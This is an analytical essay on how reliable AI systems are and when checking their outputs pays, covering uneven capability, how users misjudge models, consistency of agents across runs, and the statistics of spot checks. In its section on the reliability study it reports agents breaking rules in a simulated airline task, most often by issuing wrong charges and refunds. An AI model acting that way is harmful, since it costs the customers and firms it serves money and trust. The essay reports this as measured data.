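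A random task is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one, because wide gaps take up more of the line. Gans illustrates this with a bridge that alternates between safe 2-metre spans and unsafe 8-metre spans. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the span under their feet averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Someone who could tolerate an average of up to 6 metres would accept the bridge if they used the engineer's average, but reject it if they used the average for a person crossing.

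When the known points fall completely at random, the effect is larger. Suppose the gaps have an average length of 1. From any randomly chosen task, the average distance to the next known point on the right is 1. The average distance to the nearest one on the left is also 1, so the gap around the task has an average length of 2. The general formula is:

E[X\*] = E[X²] / E[X]

Here X is the length of a gap and X\* is the length of the gap around a random task. For gaps that arise at random with an average length of 1, E[X²] is 2, so the average of X\* is again 2. The average squared error within a gap of length X is X/6. A user should therefore expect a squared error of 2/6 on a random task, twice the 1/6 for a gap of average length.

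More training or a larger model corresponds to more known points. If their number doubles, the average gap shrinks to 1/2 and the average gap around a random task shrinks to 1. Errors halve, but the average gap around a random task is still twice the overall average, because the new points also fall at random and leave some wide gaps. A benchmark average can therefore rise while users keep running into surprising failures.

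Even spacing would remove the penalty, because if every gap had a length of exactly 1, a random task would also fall in a gap of length 1. Spacing the same number of points evenly would therefore help users as much as having twice as many. Developers can move toward even spacing by finding the areas where a model fails most and collecting data for them.

Gans also calculates the value of knowing where the gaps are. If a system's losses on bad tasks cancel out its gains on good ones, using it on everything brings no net benefit. By Gans's formula, a user who could see how uncertain such a system was about each task, and used it only where it helped, would get about a third of the benefit of a system that was always right. But learning this from experience is slow when there are many kinds of task.

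### Benchmarks and a firm's own work

Gans's theoretical model contains no data about real AI systems, and its assumption that tasks are spread evenly is doubtful. For instance, people ask many questions about popular programming languages, which are also well covered in training text. Users whose questions cluster where a system is strong will do better than the average gap suggests. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a retitled version of the work, states more generally that an organisation does worse than a benchmark predicts exactly when the system is worst at the tasks the organisation gives it most often.

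For example, suppose a developer tests two releases of a model on three kinds of document, and two firms are deciding whether to upgrade.

| Kind of document | Accuracy of old release | Accuracy of new release | Share of benchmark | Share of firm A's work | Share of firm B's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed forms | 98% | 99% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Tables | 90% | 99% | 30% | 15% | 20% |
| Handwritten notes | 60% | 55% | 20% | 5% | 70% |

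The old release scores 88% on the benchmark, but it would be right about 95% of the time at firm A and 70% at firm B. The new release raises the benchmark score to 90% and firm A's accuracy to 97%, but lowers firm B's to 68%. Firm B could not tell from the benchmark averages that its accuracy would fall, so Gans recommends that developers publish results by category, which each organisation can reweight to match its own work. This works only if a firm knows its own mix of tasks and the categories are fine enough to separate what the model does well from what it does badly.

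### How people generalise from what they see

Most users have no such breakdown and must generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show that a better model can therefore give worse results in use. Suppose one model can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who has seen it solve multivariable problems may reasonably give it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, it will get a third of the questions wrong. A user who realises that the first model can only do arithmetic will give it only arithmetic questions and get no wrong answers.

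To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked online participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed participants how a model had responded to a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two collections of benchmarks, and the survey produced 18,972 examples.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs likely to change minds. When people did generalise, they did so predictably. BERT, a small and fairly old language model, was better than larger and newer models at predicting which questions would change people's beliefs.

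The researchers used these predictions to estimate how well various models would answer the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models did better when mistakes had minor consequences, but when the consequences were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because a short interaction left people overconfident about them. This may be because people with a lot at stake only give a model questions they feel sure it can answer. They rarely feel that sure about a weak model, but they can feel that sure about a strong one after a few good answers, even on questions it will get wrong. The models are old and the researchers simulated the decisions to use them, so we don't know how large the effect is today.

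People seem to make these mistakes partly because they judge AI by human standards. In *Human Learning about AI Performance*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people expect an AI to struggle with tasks humans find hard and succeed at tasks humans find easy. According to a later abstract of their paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), this can also lead to underreliance. People who see an AI fail an easy task may judge it incompetent, as they would a colleague, even though it may still perform well overall.

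The abstract also describes a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Its unhelpful answers reduced users' trust and engagement significantly more when they didn't resemble the answer a person would expect, even though both kinds of unhelpful answer were equally uninformative about the AI's abilities. *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs* (Raux, 2024), a registered plan for another experiment, predicts that people will end up using AI for some tasks at which it is relatively worse than humans.

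People make similar assumptions about an AI's decisions. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), researchers instructed GPT-4o to make choices on behalf of a human user and asked participants to predict those choices. On average, the predictions were much closer to what participants chose for themselves than to what GPT-4o chose.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, did not find that errors on easy tasks put people off AI more than errors on hard ones. We would expect that effect if people held AI to human standards. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50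 cents if it drew the right diagram. The bidding rules made it best for each person to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

More errors led to lower bids, as expected. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Participants who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25 cents, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their survey ratings of how useful they expected AI to be fell slightly further after errors on easy diagrams. This fits the distinction between trust and reliance, although the effect was small and came from a secondary test.

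Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate a strange pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. People accept, for example, that a calculator can multiply but not talk. In the experiment, the tasks appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so either pattern was easy to notice. Real language models seldom have such orderly weak spots, so the result may not apply to them.

The bids also varied little with the error rates participants saw. When the reward is 50 cents, a tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 45 cents per attempt, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25 cents. If participants had expected the error rates they saw to continue and had bid the average winnings, the bids would have differed by 20 cents, but they differed by only 6. In Lee and See's terms, participants' trust had poor resolution, because a large difference in performance produced only a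 small difference in reliance. Some of the shortfall may have other causes, since participants had to write their own descriptions and may have doubted their skill at it, or disliked the gamble.

### Different results from the same request

Users have to allow for variation between runs even when they know which tasks a model can do. The most detailed evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026 and include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

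The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, work with files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works as an airline's customer service representative, talking to simulated customers and changing their bookings. The agents attempted each task five times with identical instructions. The researchers also reworded every task in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, and another language model checked for broken rules.

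From these runs they calculated twelve measures of reliability in four groups.

| Group | What the measures cover | What happened as models improved |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (four measures) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same | Little improvement; outcomes varied a lot, and the order of actions varied more than the choice of actions |
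| Robustness (three) | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request | Most models coped well with failures and new formats; the effect of rewording differed widely between models |
| Predictability (three) | Whether confidence matches accuracy, whether it separates successes from failures, and a combination of the two | The match improved noticeably; the separation generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
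| Safety (two) | How often agents broke rules, and how serious the violations were | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation |

Their overall score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, because a good average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of releases, the score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. The researchers suggest that τ-bench makes consistent behaviour easier because it limits what an agent can do. An agent searching the open web may run an entirely different search if the wording changes slightly, and any error then grows with each step.

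Consistency of outcomes is the measure closest to a user's experience. If an agent succeeds on a task in a fraction p of its runs, the task scores (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that approves a refund in three of five runs and refuses it in the other two scores only 0.04, and two customers with the same claim could get opposite answers.

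By this measure, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this may be because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem. But a model that fails a task every time also gets a full score for consistency on it, so a weak model can score well by never solving the hard tasks.

An average success rate hides this variation, but it shows up in pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs, and pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. The agents in this example all have an average success rate of 70%.

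| Agent | Success rate by task | At least one success in five runs | Success in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every task | 99.8% | 17% |
| B | 100% on half the tasks, 40% on the rest | 96% | 51% |
| C | 100% on seven tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 70% | 70% |

The wider the gap between the two statistics, the more an agent's failures depend on the run rather than the task. Agent A's failures depend entirely on the run, while agent C's depend entirely on the task. Rabanser and colleagues found a clear gap in the agents they tested, which often failed to repeat their successes. A firm that wants correct responses to five identical requests needs to know the chance that all five runs succeed.

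The length of task an agent can handle also depends on the success rate required. METR's usual time horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time, a rate few employers would accept. METR's horizons for an 80% success rate are necessarily shorter for the same model. As a rough guide, suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work. If it completes 10-hour tasks half the time, it completes tasks of about 3.2 hours 80% of the time. For a 99% success rate, the tasks could last only about 9 minutes. The real ratios depend on how quickly an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but a 10-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for 10 hours.

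### Limits of the reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the two benchmarks they used cover only a small part of what agents do. They used a single harness for each benchmark, and a different one might have produced a different pattern. The safety results rely on a language model's judgement, which is sometimes wrong. They also concede that the way they chose and combined their measures is partly subjective.

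The variation between runs may be greater in practice than in the study. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, to zero wherever they could. In those models, the remaining differences came from factors such as rounding in the calculations and the load on the provider's servers. Products often use a higher temperature because it can improve results, but the researchers warn that this could reduce consistency.

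Five runs per task is also a small number. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but with five runs it would score 0.2 on average, because five results can never split evenly and are sometimes all the same. The scores are more useful for comparing agents than as precise measurements.

### When the test is wrong

Some apparent failures are caused by errors in the benchmark. The original airline section of τ-bench had 50 tasks, and Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26, so each task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of an agent's score.

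Accuracy was significantly higher on the 26 sound tasks than on all 50, and agents' confidence matched their results better. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer is marked wrong and looks overconfident. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so faulty tasks can't explain the variation between runs.

Errors in a test matter more as models get better. Suppose a benchmark marks every answer wrong on 10% of its tasks, and a model would really fail only 2% of the time. The benchmark will record failures on 11.8% of the tasks, and about 85% of those failures will come from the faulty ones. This could make two excellent models impossible to tell apart, or lead a firm to reject one that was good enough. Other faults, such as accepting incomplete answers, make a model seem more dependable than it is. A deployer can find the first kind of fault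 by checking a sample of recorded failures by hand, but finding the second kind requires checking successes as well.

### Will more capable models be reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that these problems would disappear if models improved until they were perfect, since a model that is always right is also consistent and has no weak spots. They consider this irrelevant in practice because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as the old ones become too easy.

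Gans's model supports the reply more than its emphasis on lasting unevenness suggests. Doubling the number of known points leaves the gaps just as uneven relative to their average, but a user cares about how wide they are. Suppose the average gap is 1 and a user can tolerate gaps up to 3. About 20% of random tasks will fall in gaps wider than 3. With twice as many known points, that share drops to 1.7%, and with four times as many, it drops below 0.01%. So if the set of tasks and the tolerance for error stay fixed, enough capability removes nearly all the failures.

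The reliability study gives mixed evidence on whether reliability follows from capability. Newer models broke fewer rules and their confidence was more accurate, although they were still far from perfect. Models that reason at length before answering were also generally more reliable than those that don't. But two years of rising accuracy barely changed the overall reliability score on GAIA, and consistency did not reliably improve with model size. If reliability simply followed from capability at the levels models have reached so far, the two should have risen together on both benchmarks.

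An agent also has to be extremely accurate to work consistently over many requests. If it is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of handling 100 requests without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance is 90%. The first agent may be very useful to a person who reviews each result, but it would be a poor choice for issuing refunds without supervision.

Whether the reply holds for an office therefore depends largely on how that office uses each new model. If it keeps giving newer models the same leases, both kinds of variation should eventually become too small to matter. More often, an office uses a better model for work the old one couldn't do. The new model succeeds least consistently on that work, and the office has the least experience of the model's weak spots there.

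## When is an output worth checking, and how much testing lets one stop?

A check is worth making when the losses it prevents are, on average, greater than its cost. Let p be the model's error rate, L the loss from an error that gets through, c the cost of a check, and d the share of errors the check catches. An unchecked output then costs pL on average. A checked output costs c, plus p(1 − d)L for the errors the check misses. Checking is cheaper when pL is greater than c + p(1 − d)L, which simplifies to:

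p × d × L > c

The two sides are equal at the break-even error rate, which is c / (d × L). If fixing a caught error also costs money, L must be reduced by that cost, because the check saves only the difference.

A hypothetical firm uses a language model to extract termination dates from 2,000 contracts a month. Checking a date costs $5 and catches 90% of errors, and a missed error costs $200. Checking therefore saves money if the model's error rate is above 5 / (0.9 × 200), or about 2.8%.

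| Model's error rate | Wrong dates a month | Monthly cost with no checks | Monthly cost of checking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | $4,000 | $10,400 |
| 2.8% | 56 | about $11,100 | about $11,100 |
| 5% | 100 | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| 10% | 200 | $40,000 | $14,000 |

Near the break-even rate, checking and not checking cost the firm about the same. Further away, needless checking wastes at most the $10,000 a month that the checks cost, but failing to check at an error rate of 10% wastes $26,000.

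Factories used this arithmetic long before language models existed. W. Edwards Deming, an American quality-control statistician, described an "all-or-none rule" for incoming parts in *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* explains that, under certain conditions, it is cheapest to inspect either every part or none. One condition is that the factory tests the finished product before it leaves, so every bad part is found. Offices often have no such final test. A wrong termination date can sit in a database until the contract renews by mistake, which makes L harder to estimate.

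*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer behaves this way when it checks another AI's drafts. The prompt gave the reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, an error rate, a time of 3 minutes for each lookup, and a loss of 10 hours for each missed error. A full check took 27 minutes, so the break-even error rate was 27/600, or 4.5%. In almost every review, the reviewer checked either everything or nothing, and it switched from nothing to everything near that rate. At an error rate of 5%, where the expected time was nearly the same either way, it checked every line in 54% of reviews. Unlike the reviewer, which got all these numbers in its prompt, an office has to find its own.

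### Estimating the numbers

The error rate depends on what the reviewer counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) examined AI scribes, products that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. The share of notes with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. A firm could use a strict or a lenient count, as long as L covers the same errors. If it counts dates in the wrong format as errors, p will be high but the average loss will be far below $200. Combining a strict count with the loss from a serious error makes checks look much more valuable than they are.

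A firm can measure d by planting errors in a batch and counting how many the checkers find. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) did this with AI reviewers of AI-written code and analysis. The reviewers' combined findings matched only 56.7% of the planted errors. At that catch rate, a $5 check on the firm's contracts would break even at an error rate of 4.4%. An automated check might cost only 50 cents, which would lower the break-even error rate to 0.44%, so it could be worth running on every contract even though it would miss nearly half the errors.

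The automated check also affects whether a human check is worthwhile afterwards. If the model gets 5% of the dates wrong and the automated check removes 56.7% of those errors, about 2.2% of the dates are still wrong, which is below the 2.8% break-even rate for a human check. People would probably also catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, since errors that survive one check tend to be harder to spot, and this would raise the break-even rate.

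Checks can raise false alarms too. If a check flags a share f of correct outputs, and each false alarm costs an amount a to resolve, it is worthwhile only when:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × a

If the check wrongly flags 10% of correct dates and each false alarm costs $15, the firm's break-even error rate rises from 2.8% to 3.6%. At an error rate of 2%, about 84% of the flags would be false. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of language models that check citations, found that these models are worth using only in a narrow range of cases, mainly where errors are common or where a later human review removes the false alarms.

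### How many clean test cases are enough?

To stop checking, the firm needs evidence that the model's true error rate is below 2.8%. It could draw contracts at random from its own files, run the model on them, and have a lawyer establish the right dates. If the lawyer finds no errors, the true rate could still be above zero. With an error rate of p, the chance that n independent cases all come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

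(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death, and said it applies when n is above 30. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial.

For the firm, the bound reaches 2.8% after about 107 clean cases. The number grows in proportion to the loss from an error.

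| Loss from a missed error | Break-even error rate | Clean cases needed | Time to receive that many contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.8% | about 107 | 2 days |
| $2,000 | 0.28% | about 1,080 | 16 days |
| $20,000 | 0.028% | about 10,800 | 5.4 months |
| $200,000 | 0.0028% | about 108,000 | 4.5 years |

When errors are expensive, a firm has to keep checking outputs long after the model looks perfect. If a missed date costs $20,000, a month of contracts handled without a mistake would give the firm less than a fifth of the evidence it needs to stop checking.

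The table assumes that the lawyer catches every error. If the firm tests the model with its ordinary $5 check instead, the catch rate cancels out and the number of clean cases needed is 3L/c, which is 120 for a $200 loss and 12,000 for a $20,000 loss. Since each case costs c to check, the whole test costs about 3L, as much as three missed errors, whatever the price of a check.

A good model can easily fail a test that allows no errors. A model with a true error rate of 1%, well below break-even, has only a 34% chance of getting all 107 cases right. The firm would reject it about two times in three and keep paying for checks it doesn't need. The firm could instead use a longer test that allows some errors. Establishing the same bound takes about 170 cases if one is wrong and about 225 if two are.

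### Upper bound or best estimate?

The 95% bound is deliberately cautious. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue that it is better to be candid than conservative. They start with a prior, a distribution that describes how likely each possible error rate seemed before the test, and update it with the results. The average cost of leaving outputs unchecked is proportional to the error rate, p, so a firm that wants only to minimise its average cost can use the mean of the updated distribution. If every error rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely before the test, the mean after n clean cases is 1/(n + 2). That falls below 2.8% after 35 cases, a third of the number needed for the bound.

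But even when a test finds no errors, the prior still has a lot of influence on the result. Statisticians have several standard priors for expressing ignorance, and a different one would let the firm stop after about half as many cases. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend a prior based on real knowledge. In one of their examples, doctors gave a new contrast agent for medical imaging to 167 patients, and none had a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the risk is at most 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. If the doctors expected a similar risk from the new agent, and were 95% sure it was below 0.75%, their estimate after the 167 patients would be 0.022%, with an upper bound of 0.11%.

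A cautious estimate of one number can also lead to a reckless estimate of another. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if the rule of three's upper bound was used as the test's false-positive rate, and 5.3% if the researchers' best estimate was used. An office could make a similar mistake if its staff get 2% of dates wrong and a model has made no errors in 107 cases. If the office considers only the upper bound on the model's error rate, it will keep using staff, even though the model is probably more accurate.

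The best estimate seems the better guide for the contract firm when errors cost $200 and it can resume checks at any time. The bound suits decisions that are hard to reverse, such as dismissing the people who do the checking. There is also little to base a prior on when an ability is new. Even the previous release's record on this task may not carry over, because models are so uneven.

### Software that must almost never fail

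Engineers who certify aircraft software faced an extreme form of the same problem decades ago. Their most quoted requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, so testers would wait more than 1.1 million years to see one failure on a single machine, or 114 years with 10,000 machines running at once.

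The two NASA researchers also examined ways to shorten the wait. In one, testers fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For a program from an earlier experiment, testers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, shared failures were much more common than independence would predict. And nobody can confirm that failures are independent when the software is very reliable. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together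 once in 10 million hours. Shared failures are then 1,000 times more common than if the versions were independent, yet a 100-year test would probably not produce any.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period without failures establishes. If an observer starts out with no relevant knowledge, and a program then runs for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

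t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A clean run therefore has only a 50% chance of continuing for as long again. The formula works for contracts as well as hours. After 107 clean cases, the model has about a 5% chance of getting all of next month's 2,000 contracts right. After 10,800, the chance is 84%, which leaves a 16% chance of at least one $20,000 loss next month if nobody checks.

An attempt to fix one fault can introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to regain confidence after a repair except another long run without failures. An update to a language model can change much more than a single repair does. A firm whose errors cost $20,000 each would have to restart its five-month test with each release, and might receive the next release before it finished.

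The supplier's record is only a partial substitute. Another of their formulas gives a development method that has succeeded n times out of n an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding next time, again assuming the observer knows nothing else. After five good releases in a row, the chance that the sixth is good would be 6/7, or about 86%.

Cheaper computing has since made very long tests possible on simulated machines. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, said that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the method for judging outputs is itself reliable. For instance, a 2% chance that the firm's answer key misses a type of error affecting 5% of contracts adds 0.1 percentage points to the expected error rate, which is more than three times the break-even rate for a $20,000 loss. Marking more test cases with the same key would not reduce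 that figure.

They also denied setting a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much confidence the user wants. Most uses of language models don't need anything close to aviation's standards, and a firm whose errors cost $200 each can finish its test in two days.

### What breaks the calculation

Test cases that don't resemble real work are probably the most common problem. If all 107 test contracts are typed, but a tenth of the firm's contracts are scans on which the model is wrong 30% of the time, the real error rate is at least 3%, which is above break-even. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. Choosing test cases at random from recent work solves this until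 the work changes. If the firm wants to decide separately about typed contracts, scans and amendments, it needs about 107 error-free cases of each.

The 3/n bound also assumes that cases are independent, but errors can cluster. The firm might deal with hundreds of suppliers, each with its own template, and draw all 107 test contracts from 20 of them. If the model gets a given template either always right or always wrong, the test contains only 20 independent cases, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 14%. Clustering also weakens second checks, because some inputs are hard for everyone, and a system is more likely to fail on an input where another has failed. Two checks that each catch 90% of errors would together catch 99% if their misses were independent, but in practice they will catch fewer.

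An average loss can hide a rare, very large one. In the contract example, the $200 average could come from 999 missed dates that cost about $100 each and one that costs $100,000. At an error rate of 1%, checks aren't worthwhile under the rule based on the average. But without them, each year the firm would miss about 240 wrong dates and have a 21% chance of at least one $100,000 loss.

If the organization can tell in advance which contracts carry the large loss, about two contracts a month would need a check, at a total cost of $10, and the rest would have a break-even rate of 5.6%. If it can't tell them apart and could not survive the loss, it should not base the decision on an average.

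### When it is cheaper to do the task by hand

Besides checking the model's outputs or leaving them unchecked, the firm could stop using the model. Suppose an employee without the model spends $12 worth of time finding each date and gets 1% of the dates wrong. Each contract then costs $14, including $2 in expected losses from errors. Using a model with a 5% error rate and checking every output costs about $6 per contract, so the model is still worth using.

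By contrast, a lawyer checking a model's opinion on whether a clause is enforceable may have to read the same clause and cases as a lawyer starting afresh. If a fresh opinion costs $300, a check costs $270, and the lawyer has to redo the 20% of opinions that are wrong, using the model costs an average of $330 per opinion. It would be cheaper not to use the model, unless an unchecked opinion is good enough.

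*The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, distinguishes document-heavy from judgement-heavy work. It argues that the effort of checking limits deployment more than the frequency of errors does, and that vendors running pilots rarely report what determines that effort, such as whether a reader can trace the model's citations. A demonstration in which a model writes a good legal opinion in seconds doesn't show how long a lawyer would need to confirm it.

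Using a better model is sometimes cheaper than reviewing a weaker model's output. In a small test with 20 sets of documents, *Counting the Bandages* compared reviewed drafts from Haiku, Anthropic's smaller model, with unreviewed drafts from the larger Sonnet. No errors got through either way, but the reviewed Haiku drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

### Checking part of a report

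People often check a few statements in a long document and, if those are right, accept the rest. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much such a check is worth. If two of a report's 40 claims are false and a reader checks five at random, the chance that both errors are among the 35 unchecked claims is 35/40 × 34/39, or 76%. A reader who recognises only 90% of the errors they look at would pass the report 79% of the time.

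The general formula for n claims, f false claims and b checks is:

q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

Here q is the chance that a report with errors passes, and C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. If a share g of all reports have no errors, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a report which passes is free of errors:

g / (g + (1 − g)q)

Bańka and Chudziak call this the predictive value of a pass. The table applies it to a set of reports, half with no errors and half with two errors each.

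| Claims in the report | Chance that a report with two errors passes five checks | Chance that a report which passes has no errors | Checks needed to raise that chance to 80% | Checks needed to raise it to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 | 53 |

Five successful checks on the 40-claim report raise the reader's confidence that it is free of errors only from 50% to 57%. The reader should accept a report that passes the checks if the chance that it is free of errors is at least L/(V + L), where V is the value of a good report and L is the loss from a bad one. If L is four times V, the threshold is 80%, and the reader has to check half of the claims to reach it.

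To test the model, the researchers built artificial reports from statements already labelled as supported or unsupported, then sampled claims from each report. The results closely matched the formula, but this was almost guaranteed because the experiment used random sampling and treated the labels as a perfect check. The experiment provides no evidence about how well people check real reports, where some claims matter more than others and errors may be related.

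Spot checks lose the most value when errors are few. If a fifth of the claims in every bad report are false, five successful checks on an 80-claim report leave a 76% chance that it has no errors, compared with 53% if each bad report has only two false claims. Better models may well produce more reports with only a couple of mistakes, which spot checks often miss. If a check does find an error, no further checks are needed to show that the report is bad.

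Spot checks are much better at measuring a model's average error rate than at assessing any one report. Checking five random claims from each of 400 reports gives a sample of 2,000 claims, enough for a good estimate of the share of claims that are wrong. Deployers can use samples like this to monitor a model after launch.

When a reader can make only a few checks, the break-even rule suggests starting with the claims for which p × d × L is largest relative to the cost of a check. These are not always the claims most likely to be wrong, because a reviewer may be unable to spot some kinds of error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compared the two approaches on 200 items, with capacity to review a fifth of them. Taking account of what a review could achieve barely changed the score for exposure to wrong answers, from 0.64 to 0.63. The reviewed items included every altered number but no statement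 whose scope had been distorted. A firm that ranks its checks this way should expect to miss the errors that are hardest to check.

### Workers and institutions want different amounts of checking

The person who decides whether to make a check is often not the one who bears the loss. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI and leave the result unchecked. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task themselves. In the notation used above, the worker's gain from checking with effort s is:

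p × d(s) × L − c(s)

More checking catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort catches fewer than the last and costs at least as much. A worker who accepts a bad output instead of redoing the task loses, on average, L = (B + F) × w − R, where B is the benefit to the worker of a successful task, F is the loss from a failed one, w is the chance that redoing the task succeeds, and R is the cost of redoing it.

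The institution has its own values for B and F, and it weighs the worker's effort differently. In the paper's main illustration, B + F is 14 for the worker and 26 for the institution, and the institution gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker gives it. It therefore wants more checking than the worker has reason to do.

A missed error costs the contract firm $200, but an employee might feel it as a $50 loss, through awkward conversations and extra work. If a check takes $5 worth of effort, the break-even error rate is 11% for the employee and 2.8% for the firm. When the error rate is between these two, a rational employee will skip checks that the firm wants. Conversely, a professional who is personally liable for mistakes may check more than their employer would like.

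In this situation, a better model can produce worse results. If the model's error rate is 12%, the employee checks every date and about 24 wrong ones get through each month. When a new release cuts the error rate to 10%, the employee stops checking and 200 get through. Huang and colleagues show that abrupt switches like this arise under fairly general assumptions, even when the worker is neither lazy nor mistaken. They also find that a slight difference in two workers' ability to spot errors can lead one to check and the other not to. Access to AI can therefore make good checkers more valuable to an institution and weak checkers less valuable.

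The worker in their model knows the AI's error rate and weighs the trade-offs correctly. Real workers often don't, so we can't tell from the model how common these switches are. The model is useful for identifying what an employer could change. If the worker and the institution had the same stakes and counted effort the same way, access to AI could not make the worker less valuable to the institution. The researchers find that partial fixes to incentives, and improvements to the AI, can help the institution up to a point and then harm it.

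### Does generation get cheaper faster than verification?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar argument to the whole economy. They expect the cost of automating a task to fall exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience. AI agents will then be able to do more and more work that nobody can afford to check.

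For example, once extracting a date costs the contract firm almost nothing, the firm might as well extract 50 facts from every contract. It would then have 100,000 outputs a month, and checking them all at $5 each would cost $500,000.

Catalini and colleagues think firms will often profit from deploying unchecked AI because others bear part of the loss when it fails. They also expect a shortage of people who can check. Junior staff acquire expertise through routine work, so a firm that automates that work trains fewer experts. In the rule, c rises or d falls while the amount to check grows. They warn that having one AI check another creates false confidence because the two share blind spots.

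The argument's weakest assumption is that verification stays expensive. *HALLMARK* reports that rule-based tools check a citation for a fraction of a cent, and that one of them performs about as well as a language model working as an agent. AI can also make slower checks cheaper. In *One note in three*, searching 565 medical notes for errors cost about $530 in model calls, including those for a second stage that rejected about nine in ten of the suspected errors.

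The amount of work that needs checking can also change. If better models bring the error rate below break-even, a firm can stop checking even if c stays the same. This is realistic when an error costs $200 but much harder when it costs $20,000, because the firm then needs thousands of cases to establish that the rate is low enough, and a new model may be released before it has them.

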